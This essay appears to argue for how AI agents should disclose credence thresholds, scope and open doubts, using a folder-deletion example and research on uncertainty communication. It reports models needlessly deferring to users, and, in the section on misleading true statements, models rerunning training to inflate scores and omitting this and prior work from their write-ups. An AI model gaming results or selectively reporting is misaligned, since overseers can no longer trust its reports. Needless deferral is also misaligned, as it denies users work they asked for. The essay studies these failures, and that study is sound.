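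The experiments give some reason to doubt that. In one test, Zhao and colleagues added a line telling agents to act only within what the user's words authorized, and to ask if more than one record fitted. Seven of the 36 earlier models then usually acted when one record matched and mostly held back when two did. Sixteen models given the same line acted in at most a quarter of runs even when only one record matched. Fear of blame may not be the cause, but the user gets the same needless deferral.

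An employee's choice depends heavily on what the forum asks about. At a credence of 0.978, deleting the folder has an expected utility of about 5.7 for its owner, but an employee who would be blamed for lost files and never thanked for free space does better to leave every folder alone. The administrator can correct this by reviewing a sample of the folders he left in place as well as the ones he deleted, and asking for his reasons in both cases. If he deleted a folder on good evidence and it turned out to be in use, she should correct the evidence and let him carry on.

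## Stating the threshold, the scope and the open questions

The administrator can correct the evidence behind a deletion only if the agent has told her what that evidence was. She also needs to know how sure the agent had to be before deleting, where and for how long its conclusion holds, and what was still uncertain when it acted. If the agent discloses all this without being asked, other people can find its mistakes, including people it wouldn't have thought to consult.

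### How sure the agent had to be

An agent should state the credence threshold for acting, who set it and the credence the agent reached. If it reports only that a folder "met the threshold for deletion", readers can't tell whether its credence was 0.951 or 0.999, or whether the threshold was 0.95 or 0.5.

The source of the threshold matters because people disagree about how bad a mistake would be. A colleague who keeps the only copy of her survey data in the folder might require a credence of 0.995 before anyone deletes the folder, instead of 0.95. If she reads that the agent reached 0.978, she can object without disputing its evidence. Jeffrey similarly wanted people who use a scientific result to apply their own standards to it. If the agent guessed the size of the loss, it should say so, because a guess is the easiest figure to overturn.

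An agent often has more than one threshold to report. Quarantining the folder requires a credence of only 0.36, but deleting it is better than quarantining it only above 185/186, or about 0.995. At a credence of 0.978, the agent should therefore quarantine the folder. Reporting both thresholds explains why it took that step but did not delete the folder.

An agent that lowers its evidence threshold partway through, perhaps because the drive is filling up, should report both the old threshold and the new one. Otherwise it can make any decision appear to have met the threshold.

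### Where and when the conclusion holds

Makers of automated vehicles have had to be unusually precise about scope. SAE International, which writes engineering standards, uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. These can include road type, weather, time of day and traffic. In June 2023, for example, California allowed Mercedes-Benz to offer its Drive Pilot system on certain highways, in daylight, at up to 40 miles an hour.

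A system also needs a plan for leaving its domain. At SAE level 3, which includes Drive Pilot, the car asks the driver to take over. At level 4 it has to reach a safe state by itself, for instance by pulling over. In both cases the system must detect that the permitted conditions have ended, so a limit on rain is useful only if the car can detect rain. Similarly, the domain of an agent that tidies files can be limited to folders on the staff drive that have 90 days of logs and don't belong to the finance team, but not to folders nobody needs, because the agent can't observe whether somebody needs a folder.

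Staying inside the domain doesn't guarantee a good result. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had thrown her into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise later recalled the software because the car should have stayed where it was. California's regulator suspended the company's permits, partly because it said Cruise hadn't shown it the footage of the dragging at their first meeting. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. There would have been less dispute about what Cruise disclosed if the company had described the dragging in words.

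The agent must also state which records it relied on. Wu and Zhang (2026), in *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution*, ask when an auditor may call the record of an agent's action complete. The auditor first fixes the action, the attempt, the systems and stages to cover, the records each stage must produce, whose access to records counts, and a cutoff time. The auditor then judges the record "complete within scope", "incomplete" or "unknown".

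Suppose an agent asks to disable a service account. If the approver refuses, four records are due: the request, the exact action proposed, the decision and the refusal. The record is complete without a final result because no action was taken. If the approver agrees and the agent goes ahead, a final result is also due. Suppose it is due at noon but arrives at three. An audit at one o'clock finds the record incomplete, and an audit at four finds it complete but still reports the missed deadline.

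Wu and Zhang also separate three claims that people easily confuse: that a search didn't find a record, that the auditor's files don't contain it, and that it never arrived on time. A failed search supports only "unknown" unless the auditor has grounds to think the search covered everything. Under their model, as with any declaration of completeness, an auditor whose list omits a necessary record can still reach a verdict of "complete". Wu and Zhang, who work at a security company, illustrate the model only with invented cases.

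### The doubts that remain

The agent should describe each open question, explain why it matters to the decision and name something that would settle it. A reader can't act on a statement like "There may be other risks."

Engineers have a method for this in assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system, such as a railway signal, is safe enough to use. They call a reason to doubt the argument a defeater. In *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015), John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein distinguish defeaters that cast doubt on the conclusion, the evidence, or the step from the evidence to the conclusion. All three kinds can arise for the folder.

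| Defeater | What it attacks | Why it matters | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague may have opened the folder since the log check | The conclusion that nobody uses it | One real user is enough to make deletion a mistake | A fresh look at the log, or a message to the team |
| The log may have stopped recording for part of last month | The evidence | A clean log would then be weaker evidence | Comparing the log with activity that the agent knows took place |
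| The log may be accurate but leave out programs that only read files | The step from "no entries" to "no use" | A clean log would reveal nothing about such programs | The administrator's list of scheduled programs |

On their account, confidence in a conclusion grows as engineers eliminate defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. They record how many of the listed defeaters the argument has ruled out, but don't treat the result as a probability. They are right not to, because an agent could improve its count by listing doubts that are easy to dismiss. Ruling out nine of ten doubts also gives little assurance if the tenth concerns the program that reads the folder. It is more useful to work out how far each doubt could move the credence or the threshold, and to list those with the largest effect first.

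Auditors of automated decisions sometimes investigate why a system's outcomes differ between groups of people. *Causal Humility* (Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) argues that these auditors should be free to report as a finding that the evidence leaves the main question open. An indeterminate finding should specify what remains unresolved, why that matters to the claim about fairness, and what further evidence, if any, could reduce the uncertainty.

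To show how such findings arise, they ran three standard programs for inferring causes on the same data about people's incomes. The first found a direct link from sex to salary and several indirect ones. The second found a direct link from sex but no path from race. The third found a fully directed path only from marital status and left most other relationships unresolved. An auditor who had run only the second program could truthfully report that it found no path from race to salary, but would be wrong to conclude that race has no effect on salary, particularly because the data don't directly cover discrimination or inherited wealth.

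*Causal Humility* sorts findings into those that are stable across reasonable methods, those that depend on an assumption, and those that are unresolved. It leaves open which methods count as reasonable, and its demonstration doesn't establish that the three methods it used were equally good. An unresolved finding may still justify a precaution if the possible harm is serious. For example, an agent can quarantine a folder without settling whether anyone uses it.

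### Likelihood and confidence in climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives its writers one scale for how probable an outcome is and another for how well supported a finding is. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines the first scale, called likelihood, as follows.

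| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The other scale, confidence, runs from "very low" to "very high" in five steps. To choose a level, the writers judge whether the evidence is limited, medium or robust, and whether agreement is low, medium or high. No formula combines these two judgements, but more evidence and more agreement go with higher confidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell writers that confidence isn't a probability. It is closer to the weight of evidence, although expert agreement also counts.

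With separate scales, readers can tell whether a 50 percent probability is well founded, as it is for a fair coin, or only a guess about a question nobody has studied. Under the guidance, writers may not use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge.

Which scale writers use depends on how strong their grounds are. When they have high or very high confidence in a finding, they give a likelihood and needn't state the confidence. When the grounds are weaker, they usually give only a level of confidence, and when the grounds are weaker still, they just describe the evidence and the agreement. Used correctly, "very likely" therefore also implies that the probability rests on good evidence.

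The two folders both have a credence of 0.96, based on 5,000 past checks for the invoices and only 25 for the photos. An agent could call the invoices "very likely" unused, while it might claim only medium confidence that nobody uses the photos. But "very likely" covers 90 to 100 percent, so a reader can't tell whether the invoices passed the threshold of 0.95. Under the guidance, a numerical range or a full distribution is preferable when the information is good enough, and an agent that has calculated a credence should follow that advice.

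The guidance warns that groups of writers tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggests that each member write down an estimate before the discussion. It also asks for a "traceable account" of the evidence behind each key finding, so that readers can trace a rating such as "high confidence" back to the studies.

In *Confident, likely, or both?*, Janzwood notes criticism that the IPCC applied the scales inconsistently in its fifth report and that the distinctions between them remain unclear. This isn't surprising, since "I'm confident" and "it's very likely" mean nearly the same thing in ordinary English. An agent can avoid the confusion by giving a probability and then describing the evidence, for example "0.96, from 25 checks".

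### A complete disclosure and a vague one

Suppose the agent quarantines the folder on Monday, 9 November 2026, and sends the following note to everyone who can open the drive.

| Part | The agent's note |
|---|---|
| Action | I moved the folder "Old projects" to the quarantine disk at 10:00 today. The disk will delete it on 9 December unless somebody asks for it back. |
| Threshold | I needed a credence of at least 0.36 that nobody uses the folder, and reached 0.978. Deleting it today would have required about 0.995. Both thresholds follow from the gains and losses that the drive's administrator set on 2 November. |
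| Scope | My conclusion covers use of the folder up to 10:00 today. In last year's review, 90 percent of the folders on this drive were unused. The access log shows no use of this one in the past 90 days. The log catches about 80 percent of use, because it showed 16 of 20 folders that I know people use. |
| Open doubt 1 | The log doesn't record programs that only read files. If a program runs less than once a month, nobody may miss the folder before 9 December. If that were true of half the folders in use, I would have needed a credence of 0.92. A list of scheduled programs would settle this. |
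| Open doubt 2 | Twenty folders is a small sample. If the log catches only 60 percent of use, my credence falls to 0.957. Testing the log on more folders would settle this. |
| Reopening | I will restore the folder if anyone asks for a file in it, and reconsider if a new program gets access to the drive. |

If half of the people and programs that need the folder won't notice its absence in time, the average loss is half of 5 plus half of 190, or 97.5. With a gain of 9, the usual formula gives a threshold of 97.5/106.5, or about 0.92. The agent's credence is still above the threshold, so this doubt doesn't change the decision, but it is by far the most important thing in the note.

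A vaguer message might read, "I've tidied away an old folder that appears to be unused. I'm fairly confident this is safe, though some uncertainty always remains. Please let me know if you notice any problems."

| What a reader may want to check | With the complete note | With the vague note |
|---|---|---|
| Can we still get the folder back? | Yes, until 9 December | "Tidied away" could mean deleted |
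| Is the credence right? | She can redo the calculation and test the log | There is no figure to test |
| Was the requirement strict enough? | She can compare 0.36 and 0.995 with her own losses | She can't tell what the requirement was |
| Is the evidence still current? | It ends at 10:00 on 9 November | She can't tell when the agent looked, or at what |
| What might the agent have missed? | Programs that only read files | Anything |

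Suppose somebody in the finance team reads the complete note. She doesn't know what a credence is, but she knows that the accounting program reads that folder every 31 December, three weeks after the disk is due to delete it, so she asks for the folder back while it still exists. The agent hadn't thought of the accounting program. It had noticed only that its log couldn't show a certain kind of use, and she knew of one such use. The vague note would have given her no reason to reply, since on 9 November she has no problem to report.

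The complete note can also be proved wrong. If the administrator tests the log on 50 active folders and finds only 20 of them in it, the 80 percent figure was wrong. If the agent sends 1,000 notes with a credence of 0.978, about 22 of the folders should turn out to be in use, and a count of 100 would show that the agent is overconfident. Nothing that happens to the folder could disprove "some uncertainty always remains".

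### How readers take words and numbers

Readers don't always understand a probability term the way the writer meant it. Budescu, Broomell and Por, in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009), gave people sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability each one conveyed. Some of them could consult the IPCC's table defining the terms. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* summarizes this and related work. People's figures seldom matched the table, and having it at hand helped only slightly. They underestimated high probabilities and overestimated low ones. Individuals differed so much that the meanings of different terms overlapped, and some people ranked the terms in the wrong order.

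These problems also occur outside the United States and in languages other than English. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) repeated the work with 25 samples in 24 countries, using 17 languages. One sentence described more frequent heat waves as "very likely", meaning a probability above 90 percent. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, only a small minority read it that way, and the vast majority took it to mean around 70 percent. Adding numbers to the words helped considerably, and for the most extreme terms it doubled the share of readings that agreed with the IPCC's definitions.

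Where the numbers appear also matters. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested 924 people online with the terms that American intelligence agencies use. Participants either saw each term's numerical meaning in brackets beside it, could click to open a table of meanings, could hold the mouse over the term to see its meaning, or got no numbers. With the numbers in brackets, 66 percent of interpretations on average matched the official meaning, compared with 32 percent without numbers. The other two formats brought no substantial improvement. If an agent defines "very likely" in a linked document, most of its readers will therefore not learn what the term means.

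Agents and the companies that run them might expect people to trust them less if they admit doubt. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), using five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in total. People read a figure, such as the number of unemployed, either alone, with a numerical range, or with a verbal warning that it might be somewhat higher or lower. Those who saw the range or the warning thought the figure was less certain, but their trust in the number and its source fell only a little, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. Without a range, readers have to guess how large the uncertainty is. These were statistics from official or similar sources, though, and people may respond differently when software that has just moved their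 files admits doubt.

With language models, the greater danger so far seems to be that people trust them too much. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models tested are now old, but readers will probably still treat a longer explanation as a sign that the model knows the answer.

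An earlier experiment suggests that such wording can also improve decisions. Sunnie Kim and colleagues, in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), had 404 people answer medical questions with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, though they still relied on some of its wrong answers. Less personal wording, such as "it's not clear, but", had a weaker effect.

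### Doubt that gets lost between agents

An agent's output often goes to another agent, which may receive a search query, a table entry or a one-line answer with no sign of how doubtful it was. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can make an uncertain choice look reliable. Suppose an agent is choosing among three search queries. In one case it gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, and in another 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. It sends the first query both times, so the next agent can't tell from the text alone whether the choice was nearly certain or close to a guess. It may notice that the search results are poor, but it can't recover the two rejected queries, which in the second case were almost as good.

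Shi and colleagues measured how much of a model's uncertainty can still be detected after different kinds of handoff. They had a small model, Qwen-1.5B, answer each question 20 times using web search, and counted it as uncertain about a question if its 20 answers had many different meanings. They then tested how well a second program could detect this uncertainty from what the model passed on. The middle column below gives the chance that the program ranks a question the model was uncertain about above one it wasn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

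| What the model passes on | Ranking score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Its answer | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Its answer and an uncertainty score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Its answer and a description of its doubts | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Its answer and data from its internal state | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The accuracy column may make the first three methods look better than they are. The model was highly uncertain about 79 percent of the questions by the paper's strictest definition. If the test used the same definition, a program that always answered "uncertain" would have been about as accurate as one that read the description. The ranking scores don't have this problem, and they show a clear order among the methods.

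Shi and colleagues conclude that agents should pass on part of their internal state, but this requires access to the model's workings, and people can't read the result. The comparison between the second and third rows is more useful for disclosures that people must check. A description of the doubts preserved more than a single number did, which is a reason to list open doubts even when the agent has already stated its credence. The experiment used one small model, so the sizes of the gaps may differ in larger models.

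### Reporting that a case is still open

An agent that investigates a fault is under pressure to name a cause. *JustDiag!* (Bi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for diagnosing data-center failures that can stop without naming one. The system divides each possible explanation into claims, and specialist agents judge whether the evidence supports each claim, contradicts it or is insufficient. The system then marks the case as resolved, provisionally resolved, stalled or in need of more evidence. For a stalled case, it still reports the leading explanation, its rivals, the conflicts in the evidence and the next check to make.

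The team tested the system on 66 real incidents and compared it with a version that kept no such record. An AI judge scored each final diagnosis against an engineer's account, and separately scored how well the system had documented its evidence, rival explanations and remaining uncertainties.

| | With the record | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the diagnosis | 57.7 | 51.0 |
| Score for the documented reasoning | 50.5 | 44.0 |
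| Cases with a conclusion | 62 of 66 | 65 of 66 |
| Stalled cases | 3 | 0 |
| Average time | 457 seconds | 316 seconds |

In one stalled case, a surge of connections had coincided with heavy load and slow storage. The version without a record marked the case resolved and attributed the problem to the disks. JustDiag's leading explanation was that the surge had overwhelmed an application, but it kept the storage explanation open and named the check that would distinguish between the two. An engineer could continue the investigation from that report, but might have just replaced the disks after reading the first one.

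Three stalled cases are too few to show that the system stops in the right places. The scores also come from a language model that looks for documented rival explanations and doubts, so they will favor a system built to supply them. In a smaller test on ten incidents, Bi and colleagues removed the links between findings and evidence. The diagnosis score fell only from 53.6 to 49.1, but the reasoning score fell from 53.8 to 35.4. Someone who read only the final diagnoses would hardly have noticed the change, even though nobody could check those diagnoses against the evidence any more.

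### True statements that mislead

Keeping a record doesn't help if the agent chooses what to leave out of its report. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models had to invent a better way of training a language model. The benchmark was a recent method by human researchers that the models hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips and wrote up their own results.

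Sol's method achieved at most 35 percent of the human method's gain. It also made training slower, and after allowing for that, the part of the method that fell within the rules achieved 15 percent. Fable's method didn't improve performance. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives random variation more chances to produce a good score. If a useless method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the true value. Both models had recognized in their working that the reruns would inflate their scores, and Fable described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out.

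The write-ups also described the new mechanisms at length, although these did little, and barely acknowledged the older work behind them. Owen and Bye don't call the write-ups directly untrue. A reader might have checked each sentence, found no error and still believed that the methods were new and worked. GPT-6 Astra, a later model that had probably seen the human paper in training, scored highest by adapting the published method, which it didn't mention.

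A required form would make such omissions harder. An agent that decides for itself what is relevant can leave out whatever looks bad. If every write-up had to state how many runs the agent made, how it chose the one it reported and which earlier methods it used, Sol would have to admit the reruns or make a false statement that anyone with the logs could expose.

An honest agent may also understate its doubt without knowing it. In his newsletter, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a test in which agents measure the properties of a material and give 95 percent intervals for their results. Their simulator may leave out real physics, such as a glued joint in the sample, and they aren't told when it does. When physics was missing, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. An agent that trusts such a simulator can calculate its interval correctly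 and still be wrong, just as credences can add up to 1 when a possibility is missing. The agent should therefore name the model behind its interval as part of the scope, and report any test of whether that model fits.

### Boilerplate, excuses and overload

Disclosures tend to turn into standard wording. Once every note ends with "the log may be incomplete", people stop reading that line, even when it matters. One way to catch this is to check whether a sentence would be equally true of a different decision, as "AI can make mistakes" would be. A sentence like "the log doesn't record programs that only read files, and the disk will delete this folder on 9 December" passes this test because it is specific to the decision at hand. The administrator can also compare old notes with what went wrong later. If the doubts that agents list never include the ones that cause trouble, the lists aren't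 useful.

Worse, disclosure may make people feel freer to behave badly. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated even more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. An agent might similarly take a risk it would otherwise avoid, on the grounds that it had warned everyone.

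Uncertainty can also be used as a reason to do nothing. Zanna and colleagues point out that institutions may play it down when they want to approve a system and play it up when they want to put off fixing one. Stating the threshold in advance guards against both. A company that has promised to investigate any complaint with at least a 20 percent chance of being justified can't later dismiss one at 40 percent as "unproven". An agent that deletes a folder at a credence of 0.90 when its threshold is 0.95 has broken its own rule, and disclosing its doubts reveals the breach but doesn't excuse it.

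The objection about overload is the hardest to answer, because people ignore most disclosures. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies for *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014). Only one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the licence agreement, and most of those read little of it. Tidying a drive with 100 folders would produce 100 notes like the one about "Old projects". Zanna and colleagues acknowledge that their form for recording assumptions takes time and expertise, and they haven't tested whether people would use it or how they would read it.

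An agent can write less when less is at stake. Moving a duplicate file needs one line in a log. Mastrandrea and colleagues also allow writers to state a finding as plain fact when the evidence for it is overwhelming. An agent can leave out doubts that couldn't change anyone's decision, and it can cover 100 similar folders with one note that lists the exceptions.

The administrator should still have access to the full record, but most readers need only the part they may be able to correct. For the folder, two sentences would be enough: "I've moved 'Old projects' to quarantine, and it will be deleted on 9 December. Does any program read it less than once a month?" Someone in the finance team might well know the answer.
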